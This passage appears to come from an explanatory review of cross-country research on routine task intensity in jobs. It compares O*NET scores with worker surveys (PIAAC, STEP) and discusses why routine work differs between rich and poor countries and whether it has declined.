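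The test also checks another possible explanation, that the same broad group contains a different mix of jobs in each country. The O\*NET scores and the US survey averages both account for these differences, because they score detailed occupations and then average the scores using each country's own mix of jobs. For high-skilled occupations (managers, professionals and technicians), differences in the mix produce a standard deviation between countries of only 0.11 in the O\*NET scores, compared with 0.23 in the country-specific scores. For low-skilled occupations (craft workers, machine operators and elementary occupations), the figures are 0.11 and 0.21.

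Middle-skilled occupations, which here means clerical, service and sales jobs, are an exception, because US scores appear to exaggerate the differences between countries instead of hiding them. The standard deviation across countries is 0.59 with O\*NET scores but 0.24 with the survey scores. The extra variation appears to be an error caused mainly by street sellers and similar workers. O\*NET puts market salespersons almost four US standard deviations below the average for routine cognitive work, and street vendors of non-food goods more than five below. Such jobs are common in Ghana, Bolivia, Indonesia and Mexico, so O\*NET scores make middle-skilled work there look less routine than the work of managers and professionals. Lewandowski and colleagues call this implausible, and the survey scores do not show this pattern.

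The error can affect conclusions about wages too. *Global distribution of (non-)routine work* (2019), a summary by the German research institute IZA of an earlier, 42-country version of the study, points out that US scores overstate how much non-routine work people do in poor countries. Researchers who use these scores and find that professionals there earn more may attribute the higher pay to technology's effect on non-routine tasks, though many of these professionals do fewer such tasks than the scores imply.

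### What does this mean for the Autor–Dorn index?

Lewandowski and colleagues tested O\*NET-type scores, not the 1977 DOT ratings used in the Autor–Dorn index. Their results are still relevant to that index, because applying it abroad also assumes that workers in the same occupation do the same tasks in different countries.

The survey results apply best to the abstract score. If managers and professionals in poorer countries supervise less and solve fewer problems that take a long time, the DOT ratings very likely overstate their abstract work and therefore understate their RTI. But the survey results cannot show how large the error is, because the scales and formulas differ.

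The survey RTI leaves out manual work, so it cannot show whether the manual score, which rates coordination of hands and feet, fits a driver in Nairobi better or worse than one in New York.

The age of the DOT ratings could make them more accurate for some offices, since a workplace that still keeps its records on paper may resemble an American office of 1977 more than one of 2015. Checking this possibility would require comparing survey answers with the DOT ratings directly.

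### Why would employers divide up the work differently?

Employers decide what tasks workers in an occupation do, based partly on the equipment available. An accountant with good software can spend less time adding up figures and more time explaining to a client why profits have fallen. Without the software, the accountant may have to do the sums and have no time left for the client. Accountants should therefore have a lower RTI in countries with more computers.

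Workers' skills also affect which tasks they do, because a firm can hand over a problem only to someone who can solve it. If few clerks read well, a manager may break the work into fixed steps and decide all the exceptions personally. In the low- and middle-income countries in the study, 49 per cent of workers scored at or below the lowest level of the literacy test, compared with 14 per cent in the United States.

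Trade can divide the tasks of a single industry between countries. A company may design a phone in California, make its chips in South Korea and assemble it in a country with lower wages. Some workers at the design office and the assembly plant have the same occupation codes, but the plant gets more of the routine work. Economists expect this because routine tasks are easier to specify in advance and check from a distance, which makes them easier to send abroad.

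Lewandowski and colleagues also consider structural change, the shift of workers between sectors as an economy grows, for example from factories to schools and hospitals. A technician in a hospital may do quite different tasks from one in a car factory.

### Estimating the role of each factor

To see how closely each factor goes with routine work, Lewandowski and colleagues ran a regression on 166,542 workers in 46 countries. They had to drop Macedonia because it lacked data on trade. For a worker in a country with average income for the sample, the main part of the estimate is

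RTI = 1.671 × C − 2.213 × C² + 0.235 × F + skills + sector + other terms

C is the share of workers in the person's sector and country who use a computer at work. F is the foreign share of value added, meaning the share of the value of the sector's final products that comes from abroad. It is high in sectors that assemble imported parts. Skills include education and literacy, along with age and sex.

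The squared term allows the effect of computers to depend on how common they already are. When the share of workers with computers rises from 50 to 75 per cent, roughly the difference between China and the United States, predicted RTI falls by

2.213 × (0.75² − 0.50²) − 1.671 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.69 − 0.42 = 0.27

This is a little over a third of the Chinese–American gap of 0.76 in Park's figures.

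When computer use is below about 40 per cent, higher use is not associated with less routine work. Taken literally, the formula predicts that RTI rises by 0.17 as use increases from 10 to 35 per cent, but Lewandowski and colleagues describe the relationship in this range as rather flat. Average use in low- and middle-income countries is 36 per cent, so a country near this average has only just reached the point where further increases are associated with less routine work. Poorer countries may see little change at first as computer use grows.

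Compared with workers who have secondary education, RTI is about 0.50 lower for workers with a degree or similar qualification and 0.28 higher for those with only primary education. Workers at the top of the literacy scale have an RTI 0.27 lower than otherwise similar workers at the second-lowest level. Women have an RTI 0.24 higher than comparable men, a gap almost as large as the estimated effect of raising the share of workers who use computers from half to three quarters.

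We can combine these estimates with the characteristics of each group of countries:

| | Low- and middle-income | Less wealthy high-income | Richest high-income | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average RTI | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Computer use | 36% | 59% | 76% | 75% |
| Primary education only | 34% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Degree or similar | 32% | 34% | 42% | 42% |
| Lowest literacy level | 49% | 18% | 13% | 14% |
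| Foreign share of value added | 14% | 25% | 19% | 8% |

The share of workers with only primary education is 24 percentage points higher in low- and middle-income countries than in the United States, and the share with a degree is 10 points lower. Multiplying these gaps by the estimates gives 0.24 × 0.283 + 0.10 × 0.499, or about 0.12. The same calculation for literacy gives about 0.10. Together, education and literacy account for roughly half of the 0.45 gap in RTI, and Lewandowski and colleagues find that technology contributes slightly more. These contributions can add up to more than the gap because the contribution of structural change is negative.

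The estimates for trade are less certain. In a country with average income, a higher foreign share goes with more routine work. The effect is about twice as large in countries with a quarter of the average income and disappears at about the US income level. This fits the idea that poorer countries get the routine part of the supply chain, but the estimated change with income is too imprecise to rule out chance. The change is clear when Lewandowski and colleagues instead measure trade by how much a sector produces for use in other countries' exports and production. The effect of the foreign share is strongest among low-skilled workers, for whom a share 25 points higher goes with an RTI about 0.17 higher, whatever the country's income.

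### How much does each factor explain?

The regression also makes it possible to divide up the variation in average RTI between countries. For each country, Lewandowski and colleagues calculated the RTI that a factor alone would predict, given the country's computers, for example, or its schooling. The share of the variation they attribute to the factor is then

share = covariance(prediction from the factor, average RTI) / variance(average RTI)

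A factor gets a large positive share if it predicts a high RTI in the countries that really have one. The results, in per cent of the total variation, are:

| Workers | Technology | Skills | Globalisation | Structural change | Total explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.3 | 27.6 | 12.4 | −23.2 | 58.1 |
| High-skilled | 39.6 | 10.5 | 6.5 | −6.5 | 50.1 |
| Middle-skilled | 29.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 | −17.3 | 23.6 |
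| Low-skilled | 24.8 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 33.1 |

A negative share means that a factor would produce a difference opposite to the one observed. If only sectors and national income mattered, the countries with the most routine work would tend to have less of it than others. One reason is that some poorer countries have a smaller share of workers in manufacturing than high-income countries do. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the high RTI of these countries to computers, skills and trade instead.

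Technology has the largest share in every row of the table, but the working paper's abstract says globalisation contributes most in low-skilled occupations, as does IZA. That claim comes from a separate calculation of each country's gap with the United States. In that calculation, globalisation is the main factor for low-skilled workers in other high-income countries, such as those in central Europe that assemble cars and electronics for foreign firms. For low-skilled workers in low- and middle-income countries, the main factor is skills, followed by technology. The published abstract says only that globalisation matters more than skills for low-skilled occupations, which agrees with the table.

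Skills explain 28 per cent of the variation among all workers but much less within each skill group. This suggests that education mostly affects the mix of occupations in a country. A country with few graduates has few professionals, which raises its average RTI even if each professional does the same work as an American one.

Lewandowski and colleagues checked this by adding broad occupational groups to the regression. Occupations account for 22 per cent of the variation between countries, and the share for skills falls from 28 to 13 per cent. The share for technology falls only from 41 to 34 per cent, so most of its link with routine work is within occupational groups. For the gap between low- and middle-income countries and the United States, the working paper gives the contribution of occupations as one fifth in one place and 40 per cent in another. By either figure, most of the gap is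 within occupational groups, where researchers who use broad occupations and US scores cannot detect it.

### Why are these not causal effects?

Lewandowski and colleagues advise against using their estimates to predict how much a government would reduce routine work by putting computers in offices. They observe each country only once, so they can see that countries with more computers have less routine work, but not how work in a country changes after computers arrive.

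Cause and effect may also run in the other direction. A firm whose staff mostly do analysis will buy computers for them, while a firm that needs people to stamp forms may not. To reduce this problem, Lewandowski and colleagues used the share of computer users in the whole sector instead of whether each worker had a computer, so that no single firm's choices could affect the figure much. But a country's banks may still have many computers because they do complicated work.

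Countries with many computers also tend to have better schools, larger firms and more professional management, and the regression includes no measure of firm size or management. With only 46 countries, it is hard to separate the effect of technology from that of everything else that comes with being rich. The regression leaves unexplained more than 40 per cent of the variation between countries among all workers, and about three quarters among middle-skilled workers.

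The link between education and less routine work may not be causal. When Lewandowski and colleagues repeated the analysis using averages for 820 combinations of country and sector, sectors with more graduates did not have clearly less routine work. They conclude that the link found among individual workers probably reflects who gets which tasks within a sector. Suppose a bank has ten analytical posts and gives them to its ten best-educated employees. Education will then strongly predict who does analytical work at the bank, but an eleventh graduate may still be processing forms.

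## Do the survey studies agree, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers who score jobs from workers' own answers agree that analytical and interpersonal work is scarcer in poorer countries, but they disagree about routine work. Lewandowski and colleagues found the least routine cognitive work in the poorest countries and in some of the richest, with more of it in between. *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum* (Caunedo, Keller and Shin, 2023) found that routine cognitive work falls steadily as income rises. Both studies used PIAAC and STEP, so the disagreement probably comes from how they combined and scored the answers.

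### Predicting tasks from computer use

Because many questions differ between PIAAC and STEP, Caunedo and colleagues linked the surveys through computer use at work, which both measure in the same way. Their sample has 33 countries from PIAAC and nine from STEP. GDP per capita in the STEP countries ranges from 8 per cent of the US level in Ghana to 26 per cent in Macedonia.

They first averaged 21 PIAAC questions into scores for seven kinds of task: reading, thinking creatively, dealing with people, guiding and coaching, structure and repetition, controlling machines, and working with the hands. They calculated these scores for each broad occupation in each PIAAC country, then fitted a straight line relating each score to computer use. For reading, the line is

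reading = a + b × computer use

Reading scores for the STEP countries come from putting each occupation's computer use into the same equation. If a is 1 and b is 2, clerks with a computer-use score of 0.3 get a reading score of 1.6 (1 + 2 × 0.3), whatever they told the interviewer about reading.

Analytical work is measured by reading and creative thinking, interpersonal work by dealing with people and coaching, routine cognitive work by structure and repetition, and routine manual work by controlling machines. To get national averages, Caunedo and colleagues weighted each occupation by its share of non-farm employment in 2015. Their unit is a standard deviation across US occupations, while Lewandowski and colleagues used the standard deviation across US workers, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

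When income per person is 2.7 times as high (one unit on a logarithmic scale), analytical work is 0.46 units higher and interpersonal work 0.51 higher. Routine cognitive work is 0.25 lower and routine manual work 0.42 lower. These estimates imply that a country with 8 per cent of US income per person has about 1.2 units less of both analytical and interpersonal work than the United States, 0.6 more routine cognitive work and 1.1 more routine manual work.

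Caunedo and colleagues agree with Lewandowski and colleagues that routine intensity is high in poorer countries at least as much because non-routine work is scarce as because routine work is abundant. If we average the two non-routine estimates and the two routine ones, scarce non-routine work accounts for about three fifths of the combined gap. If we exclude routine manual work, which Lewandowski and colleagues left out of their formula, it accounts for about two thirds.

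### Different jobs, or different work in the same jobs?

A poor country can have more routine work because more people are in routine occupations, or because each occupation involves more of it. Caunedo and colleagues separated the two by comparing each country with the average country:

difference = task effect + employment effect + cross effect

The task effect is the difference there would be if the country had its own task scores but the average mix of occupations. The employment effect is the difference there would be if it had its own mix but average task scores. The cross effect is the rest of the difference, which arises because both the scores and the mix differ from the average.

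Suppose that in the average country 30 per cent of workers are professionals, with a routine score of −1, and the rest are operators, with a score of 0.5. The average score is 0.05. In a poorer country only 20 per cent are professionals, and their score is −0.6, which makes the average 0.28. The task effect is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the employment effect is 0.15. The cross effect is −0.04, because the change in professionals' work has less effect on the average when there are fewer of them. The three effects add up to the difference of 0.23.

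The table shows how each part changes when income is 2.7 times as high. It omits the cross effects, which are close to zero.

| Kind of work | Total | Task effect | Employment effect | Task effect as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 60% |
| Interpersonal | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 62% |
| Routine cognitive | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 48% |
| Routine manual | −0.41 | −0.24 | −0.20 | 57% |

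For three of the four kinds of work, differences within occupations matter more than differences in the mix of occupations. Applying US scores abroad captures only differences in the mix. When Caunedo and colleagues did this with O\*NET scores, non-routine work rose with income only a third as steeply.

The result for routine cognitive work is weaker. The task effect is −0.12 with a standard error of 0.06, which only just meets the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, and Caunedo and colleagues describe it as insignificant. There is therefore good evidence that managers in poorer countries do less analytical work than managers in richer ones, but little evidence that people in poorer countries do more routine cognitive work than people in the same occupation in richer ones.

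### What do the STEP countries show on their own?

Two other groups avoided the problem of combining surveys by using STEP alone. Lo Bello and colleagues studied 11 countries: Armenia, Bolivia, Colombia, Georgia, Ghana, Macedonia, the Philippines, Serbia, Sri Lanka, Ukraine and Vietnam. They chose STEP questions that resembled O\*NET items and compared the two sets of scores across broad occupations.

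The scores agree fairly well about which occupations involve the most analytical, interpersonal and routine manual work. They agree less about routine cognitive work, and hardly at all about non-routine manual work, where the rank correlations are small or negative in most countries. According to STEP, non-routine manual work becomes more common as countries get richer, but according to O\*NET it becomes less common.

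Part of the explanation for this is that many managers drive at work. Lo Bello and colleagues measured non-routine manual work by whether people drive or repair things in their job. In Bolivia, 64 per cent of chief executives and senior officials drive at work, and in Vietnam 46 per cent do. In the detailed occupations with the least analytical and interpersonal work, such as cleaning and farm labouring, the average is about 5 per cent. Lo Bello and colleagues suggest that people in senior jobs are more likely to own a car, in which case the driving question partly measures wealth.

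An earlier paper, *The Skill Content of Occupations across Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dicarlo, Lo Bello and colleagues, 2016), covers ten STEP countries, including Kenya and Laos but not the Philippines, Serbia or Ukraine. It compares rankings of much more detailed occupations with those from the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, the survey in which Autor and Handel asked Americans about their own tasks.

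| Kind of work | Rank correlation with the US | Rank correlation between pairs of STEP countries |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.66 to 0.95 |
| Interpersonal | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.48 to 0.93 |
| Routine and manual | −0.03 to 0.62 | −0.07 to 0.80 |

The American scores in this comparison also come from workers, so O\*NET's reliance on job analysts and occupational experts cannot be the only reason for the poor match. But the STEP countries share a questionnaire, which probably makes them look more like each other than like the United States. Some pairs of countries also have few occupations in common. The correlation of −0.07 between Sri Lanka and Vietnam comes from 14 occupations, and other pairs have as few as eight.

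Caunedo and colleagues report a much more reassuring figure. Their occupation rankings for the poorest quarter and the richest quarter of the countries they studied had a correlation above 0.95 for every kind of task. But they ranked only nine broad groups, averaged over many countries. Managers do more analytical work than labourers almost everywhere, so the high correlation is weak evidence on whether a bank teller's job is more routine than a postal clerk's.

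### Can researchers combine the two questionnaires?

Lewandowski and colleagues turned PIAAC's five-point answers into a yes or a no to match STEP. Caunedo and colleagues have several objections to this method, the first being that any such conversion is arbitrary. Some people tend to choose the ends of a scale, so someone who would say "yes" in STEP may not choose the PIAAC answer that researchers count as a yes.

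Differences in wording may be more serious. PIAAC asks how often people read articles in professional journals or scholarly publications, while the matching STEP question asks whether they have to read reports. Far more people read reports than scholarly articles, so work in STEP countries should look more analytical than it is. The true gap between rich and poor countries may therefore be larger than Lewandowski and colleagues estimate.

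The surveys also define presentations differently. PIAAC asks about speeches or presentations to five or more people, while STEP asks about formal presentations to clients or colleagues, with no minimum audience. Even within STEP, Dicarlo and colleagues report that 57 per cent of workers in Vietnam give presentations, but only 10 per cent in neighbouring Laos. Differences in translation or interviewing seem a likelier explanation than differences in jobs. Lewandowski and colleagues left Vietnam out because they considered its task data poor, but the other three groups kept it.

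When Lewandowski and colleagues compared similar STEP and PIAAC respondents, the STEP group scored 0.22 lower on analytical work. The gap disappeared after they controlled for literacy and national income, which suggests that it came from poverty and weak reading skills rather than from the questionnaire.

The test is not conclusive, because all the STEP countries are fairly poor and none of them has PIAAC data in the study. Adjusting for national income can therefore also remove an effect of the questionnaire. Only a handful of poorer PIAAC countries, such as Ecuador, Peru and Indonesia, help distinguish the effect of income from that of the questionnaire. A better test would be to ask the same workers both sets of questions.

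In the working paper version of their study, Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2022) also objected that Lewandowski and colleagues had adjusted task scores using GDP per capita, then studied how the scores varied with GDP per capita. That would be a serious flaw, but it does not seem to apply to the main results. Lewandowski and colleagues used the regressions as a check and changed only the manual scores, adding 0.17 for everyone in STEP, and their RTI excludes manual work. The published version of the Caunedo study omits this objection.

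Missing answers are another problem. Caunedo and colleagues report that 63 per cent of the answers to STEP's reading questions are missing in Ghana and 56 per cent in Sri Lanka. The average for STEP countries is 38 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent in PIAAC. Reading is an important part of analytical work in all these studies, so how missing answers are handled could change the results a great deal.

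Suppose that 37 out of 100 workers answer, and 30 of them say they read reports. The estimated share of workers who read reports is 81 per cent if the researcher drops the missing answers and 30 per cent if the researcher counts them as "no".

Counting missing answers as "no" may often be right. Lo Bello and colleagues multiplied the answer about document length by the answer to an earlier question, which suggests that interviewers first asked whether people read anything at work and skipped the details if they did not. Many "missing" answers would then come from people who read nothing at work. That would also explain why the problem is at least ten times larger for reading than for other kinds of task.

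### Does low computer use produce the result?

Caunedo and colleagues avoid the problem of missing answers, because almost everyone answered the questions about computers. But in the nine STEP countries, their method makes every task score a straight-line function of computer use, so the scores for reading, coaching and repetition all contain the same information.

Since computer use rises with income, any task associated with less computer use in PIAAC countries will automatically look more common in poorer STEP countries. The method could not easily detect a country where few people use computers and people also do little routine cognitive work, a pattern Lewandowski and colleagues report for the poorest countries. They also found that, where fewer than about 40 per cent of workers use computers, more computer use is not associated with lower RTI. A straight line fitted mainly to richer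 countries may therefore overestimate routine work in the poorest ones.

Caunedo and colleagues checked their predictions by letting the relationship between computer use and tasks differ by occupation, and then by national income. The predictions barely changed. But no PIAAC country in their sample is poorer than Ecuador, at 20 per cent of US income, so they could not test whether the relationship holds at Ghana's level. The predicted scores also closely match STEP workers' actual answers, except for work with the hands. This is better evidence, although much of the match could come from differences between occupations, since managers use computers more than labourers in every country.

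Their check on whether education explained the pattern offers a more useful test, because only two of the 28 countries with suitable data, Armenia and Bolivia, had predicted scores. Before they adjusted for education, the estimate for analytical work was 0.48, compared with 0.46 in the full sample, and the estimate for interpersonal work was also almost unchanged. So predicting scores from computer use did not create the finding about non-routine work. The estimate for routine cognitive work, however, shrank from −0.25 to −0.19, and income accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation between countries instead of 31 per cent.

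STEP survey answers give little support for a steady fall in routine work as income rises among poorer countries. In the results reported by Dicarlo and colleagues, workers rated how repetitive their jobs were on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.39 in Ghana and 3.49 in Kenya, but 3.60 in Colombia and 3.68 in Macedonia, which are both richer. The index of Lo Bello and colleagues falls with income, but it also counts a job as routine if the worker rarely learns new things. Routine cognitive work probably declines between middle-income and rich countries, but it is uncertain whether it is more or less common in the poorest countries.

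The predicted scores are also unsuitable for studying how computers affect work. The equation that produced them predicts less routine work where there are more computers, so finding that pattern across STEP countries would only reflect the equation.

### Do the questions measure rule-following?

None of the surveys includes a direct question about whether someone could write down the rules for a task, so each group of researchers chose its own substitute measures.

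| Study | What counts as routine |
|---|---|
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Being unable to change the order of tasks; filling in forms; never giving presentations |
| Caunedo and colleagues | Structure and repetition; controlling machines |
| Lo Bello and colleagues | Rarely learning new things; little autonomy; repetition; operating machines; physically demanding work |
| Dicarlo and colleagues | Little autonomy; repetition; operating machines; driving; repairing; physically demanding work |

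Several of these items measure how much freedom a worker has. In PIAAC, workers report how far they can change the sequence of their tasks. Lewandowski and colleagues matched this with a STEP question about how free people are to work in their own way, rather than following a fixed procedure or a supervisor's instructions. The STEP question combines fixed procedures and supervision, but a worker can have one without the other. For example, a woman who runs her own maize mill has no supervisor but does much the same thing with every sack.

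The miller will probably say that she is free to work as she likes, so the survey will record her work as less routine than it is. This matters more in poorer countries, where many more people work for themselves. In the pooled STEP data, service and sales workers report almost as much freedom as managers and clearly more than professionals. On a ten-point scale where higher numbers appear to mean less freedom, service and sales workers average 3.3, managers 3.1 and professionals 4.6. Selling and serving are unlikely to follow fewer rules than teaching or medicine, so many of the sellers presumably report more freedom because they have no boss.

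The question about filling in forms has a similar problem, because it measures paperwork. A doctor who records a diagnosis on a form counts as doing a routine task, while the miller, who keeps no records, does not. Both questions therefore tend to lower the routine scores of informal workers. This could be one reason Lewandowski and colleagues found so little routine cognitive work in the poorest countries.

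The question on presentations, by contrast, raises RTI twice when someone answers that they never give them, because that answer both increases the routine score and lowers the interpersonal score. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the correlation between their routine and interpersonal measures is −0.57 across US occupations, close to the −0.54 between the O\*NET measures. The overlap therefore does not seem to distort the scores in the United States, but it could do so in places where few people work in offices.

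People's answers about how repetitive their work is hardly distinguish one job from another, although asking about repetition seems more direct. On the four-point scale, managers average 3.2 and machine operators 3.4. Almost everyone in the STEP countries seems to find their work repetitive, perhaps because people compare one day with the next rather than their job with other jobs.

Some of the analytical questions are doubtful too. Lo Bello et al. and Dicarlo et al. count calculating prices as analytical, although arithmetic is a standard example of a routine task. In Ghana, 90 per cent of workers use some mathematics at work, compared with 73 per cent in Macedonia, probably because so many Ghanaians buy and sell things. Counting arithmetic as analytical therefore makes some poorer countries look less routine, while counting reading has the opposite effect.

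Manual work causes the most confusion. Dicarlo and colleagues concluded that STEP could not separate routine from non-routine manual work, because it has no question about repetitive movements, so they grouped all manual tasks with routine tasks. As a result, drivers, mechanics and electricians are among their most "routine and manual" occupations, whereas the Autor–Dorn index places drivers and electricians among the least routine low-skill occupations. Three years later, Lo Bello and colleagues used the same survey but did separate the two kinds of manual work. They counted physically demanding work as routine, so a porter who carries loads through a crowded market would score as routine, even though few machines could do that work.

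### Who is missing, and how old are the answers?

The STEP samples are mainly urban, so even the results for non-farm work may not apply outside towns. Caunedo and colleagues combined task scores for urban workers with employment figures for whole countries, so they assumed that a shopkeeper in a Ghanaian village does the same tasks as one in Accra. If village shops have fewer computers and less paperwork, the national averages are wrong by an unknown amount.

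The surveys share only one question on physical work, so Caunedo and colleagues predicted manual scores for the STEP countries from computer use. The predictions failed the check for work with the hands, so the paper's finding that non-routine manual work is much more common in poorer countries deserves little weight.

The survey answers are also getting old. Interviewers collected the STEP data between 2012 and 2016, and most of the PIAAC data in 2011 and 2012, with later rounds up to 2017. Since then, smartphones and online payments have spread, and many office workers have started to use AI systems. A shopkeeper who kept no records in 2013 may now use an app that keeps them. It is hard to guess whether jobs have become more or less routine as a result, because software can take over routine tasks but also give people more forms to fill in.

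Researchers can use PIAAC's second cycle, which began in 2022, to see how tasks have changed in the countries that took part in both cycles. But most PIAAC countries are rich, so the data cannot settle the dispute about the poorest ones. Settling it would require new interviews in countries such as Ghana and Kenya, ideally with PIAAC's questions and answer scales, a question about written procedures, and separate results for employees and the self-employed.

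### What do all the studies share?

All four groups find that analytical and interpersonal work tends to be more common in richer countries, and all four warn against assuming that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. *Global Divergence in the De-routinization of Jobs* cites research that found differences in tasks within the same occupation even among developed countries.

The four studies' agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because the studies reuse the same interviews. All their data on Ghanaian workers, for example, come from one survey of 2,987 people. If the Ghanaian interviewers misunderstood a question, or if people in Ghana and Norway mean different things by "supervise", all four studies could have the same error.

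The finding about non-routine work still deserves more confidence than the rest, because it holds with different questions, with different ways of combining the surveys, and when almost no scores are predicted. The evidence is strongest for managers, professionals and technicians, where both studies that combine PIAAC and STEP find the clearest differences between rich and poor countries. Estimates of routine work depend much more on the choice of questions, so a high RTI in a poor country is better evidence that people do little analytical and interpersonal work than that they do a lot of routine work.

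## Has routine work declined in developing countries?

Among researchers who relied on American scores or groupings of occupations, some found that routine work in developing countries held steady, some that it fell and others that it rose. Results differ less when the scores are based on local workers' answers, but they still differ. This is probably partly because each study treats farmers differently, and farmers are a large share of the workforce in many poorer countries.

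De-routinisation, a fall in the routine content of a country's work, can happen without job polarisation. In rich countries the two went together because routine jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay scale. In a country where many people are leaving badly paid farm work, middle-paid jobs can grow even if offices and factories are becoming less routine.

### Three studies, three answers

Maloney and Molina (2016), in *Are Automation and Trade Polarizing Developing Country Labor Markets, Too?*, tracked employment in nine broad ISCO groups without scoring occupations, using census data harmonised by the Minnesota Population Center. They charted 21 developing countries individually, then compared employment shares before and after 2000 in a larger set of advanced and developing countries. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

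| Occupational group | Advanced countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and legislators | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Professionals | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Technicians | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Clerks | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Service and sales workers | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Skilled farm and fishery workers | −4.8 | −11.4 |
| Craft workers | −3.6 | −0.7 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | −4.5 | 0.6 |
| Elementary occupations | −0.7 | 1.2 |

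In developing countries, the main change was that people left farming, and service and sales jobs gained the most. The changes for clerks, craft workers and machine operators were too small to distinguish from zero. Maloney and Molina concluded that these countries were not polarising on average, although the number of machine operators fell in Indonesia and grew more slowly than before in Brazil and Mexico. They reached much the same conclusion in a follow-up, *Is Automation Labor-Displacing in the Developing Countries, Too?* (2020).

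Researchers had expected the trend in routine work to differ from that in rich countries. Many poor countries had few clerks and machine operators to lose, and some were gaining such jobs as foreign companies moved production there. Computers also cost more relative to wages, so employers had less reason to replace people with them.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* found the opposite using similar occupational groups. It used employment data from about 1995 to 2012 and counted clerks, craft workers and machine operators as routine. Their share of employment fell by an average of 0.39 percentage points a year in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 0.59 in high-income ones. The World Bank gives the total fall in the poorer countries as 7.8 points, which implies a period of twenty years, although the data cover about seventeen. When it sorted occupations by the skills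 they use most, the routine share fell from 50 per cent in 2000 to 44 per cent in 2012.

China was an exception. Its routine share rose from 19 to 27 per cent between 2000 and 2010, which the World Bank attributes to machines replacing farm labour. Ethiopia, Mongolia and some Latin American countries also showed no polarisation.

The two studies may disagree partly because they start from different points. Maloney and Molina compared censuses since 2000 with all the earlier ones, some from the 1960s. If the share of machine operators rose until the mid-1990s and then fell, they could find no change where the World Bank found a decline.

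Both studies also rely on occupational groups that mix routine and non-routine work. ISCO groups drivers with machine operators, and carpenters and electricians with other craft workers. Autor and Dorn rank drivers, carpenters and electricians among the least routine low-skill occupations. So if a country gains truck drivers and loses factory machine operators, the group that includes both can grow while routine work declines.

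Das and Hilgenstock made a similar objection to the World Bank's grouping, pointing out that pharmacists have higher routine scores than railway operators. They used the Autor–Dorn scores instead, but averaged them over nine broad groups, so their index cannot reflect these differences either.

By this measure, routine work increased in developing countries. Around 1990, average RTI was −0.34 in developing countries and 0.20 in developed ones. Over the next quarter-century, it rose by 0.20 in developing countries and fell by 0.11 in developed ones, closing more than half of the gap. Average RTI rose in most Asian economies but hardly changed in Latin America.

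Das and Hilgenstock link the rise to the move out of farming and to growing participation in international supply chains. They also note that the price of machinery and other investment goods relative to consumer goods had fallen by about 15 per cent in developed countries since 1990 but risen by 13 per cent in developing ones. Employers in developing countries therefore had a weaker incentive to automate.

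The rise also depends heavily on farmers' very low score on the Autor–Dorn index, because average RTI goes up when a farmer moves to almost any other job.

### Predicting scores for countries without surveys

Scores based on surveys of local workers should help, but many large countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, have had no suitable survey. Lewandowski, Park and Schotte (2022), in *Global Divergence in the De-Routinisation of Jobs*, therefore predicted scores for these countries using data from the 47 countries with a suitable survey.

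They fitted a separate equation for each broad occupational group. For managers, professionals, technicians, clerks, and service and sales workers it has this form:

RTI = a + b × ln(GDP per capita) + c × internet use + d × years of schooling + adjustment for the detailed occupation

Internet use, measured as the share of the population online, is a proxy for computer use at work. For craft workers, machine operators and workers in elementary occupations, the equation also includes the foreign share of value added, because trade affects these jobs most. For farmers, it includes only GDP and schooling.

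For professionals, b is 0.091, c is −1.389 and d is 0.076. Suppose that one country has a GDP per capita of $5,000, 20 per cent of its people online and an average of 6 years of schooling. Another has $40,000, 85 per cent online and 12 years. The predicted difference in professionals' RTI between the richer and the poorer country is

0.091 × ln 8 − 1.389 × 0.65 + 0.076 × 6 = 0.19 − 0.90 + 0.46 = −0.26

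Professionals in the richer country therefore have less routine work, as the surveys suggest. But in all the non-farm groups, the equation links more schooling to more routine work, the opposite of what the surveys show among individual workers, though the estimate for managers is too imprecise to rule out chance. This is probably because internet use, income and schooling rise together, so the regression cannot separate their effects well. The terms combined may still give a reasonable prediction, but the equation is weak evidence for the claim by Lewandowski and colleagues that technology explains most of the differences between countries in high-skilled occupations.

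They used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose among seven versions of the equation. For each observation, they fitted each version to all the other observations, predicted the omitted value and measured the error. They mostly chose the version with the smallest errors.

Even the chosen versions predict scores poorly for some groups. They account for 36 per cent of the variation between countries among managers and 25 per cent among professionals, but only about 10 per cent among craft workers and machine operators. The typical error is between 0.19 and 0.29, depending on the group. The survey scores typically differ between countries by 0.22 to 0.28, so for a craft worker in India the prediction is little better than the average of the surveyed countries. Averages over many countries should be more reliable, because some errors cancel out.

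Lewandowski and colleagues then combined the scores with employment data from 2000 to 2017 for 87 countries, which together have over 2.5 billion workers. They used survey scores for most countries that had a survey, but predicted scores for 16 of the 25 countries in the poorest group. They used predicted scores for farmers in every country, because STEP mainly interviewed people in towns.

Lewandowski and colleagues left out nine economies poorer than Kenya because the surveys include no country that poor and the equations might not hold there. The sample therefore covers 62 per cent of employment in low- and lower-middle-income countries but well over 90 per cent in high-income ones. They warn that the sample probably overstates how much of the world's work is non-routine. Other researchers have since used a similar approach to cover 103 countries, according to *AI and jobs. A review of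 theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

### What changes when the scores are local?

Lewandowski and colleagues did every calculation twice, once with country-specific scores and once with O\*NET scores, using the same employment data.

| Result | Country-specific scores | O\*NET scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average RTI in 2017 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Trend in the poorest group since 2000 | Almost no decline | Decline similar to that in rich countries |
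| High-income countries' share of non-routine workers, 2017 | 53% | Less than half |
| Low- and middle-income countries' share of routine workers, 2017 | Almost 90% | 80% |

The trends differ even though both versions keep each occupation's score fixed over time. In poorer countries, O\*NET tends to overstate the difference between professionals' work and other work, so it also overstates the fall in RTI when people move into professional jobs.

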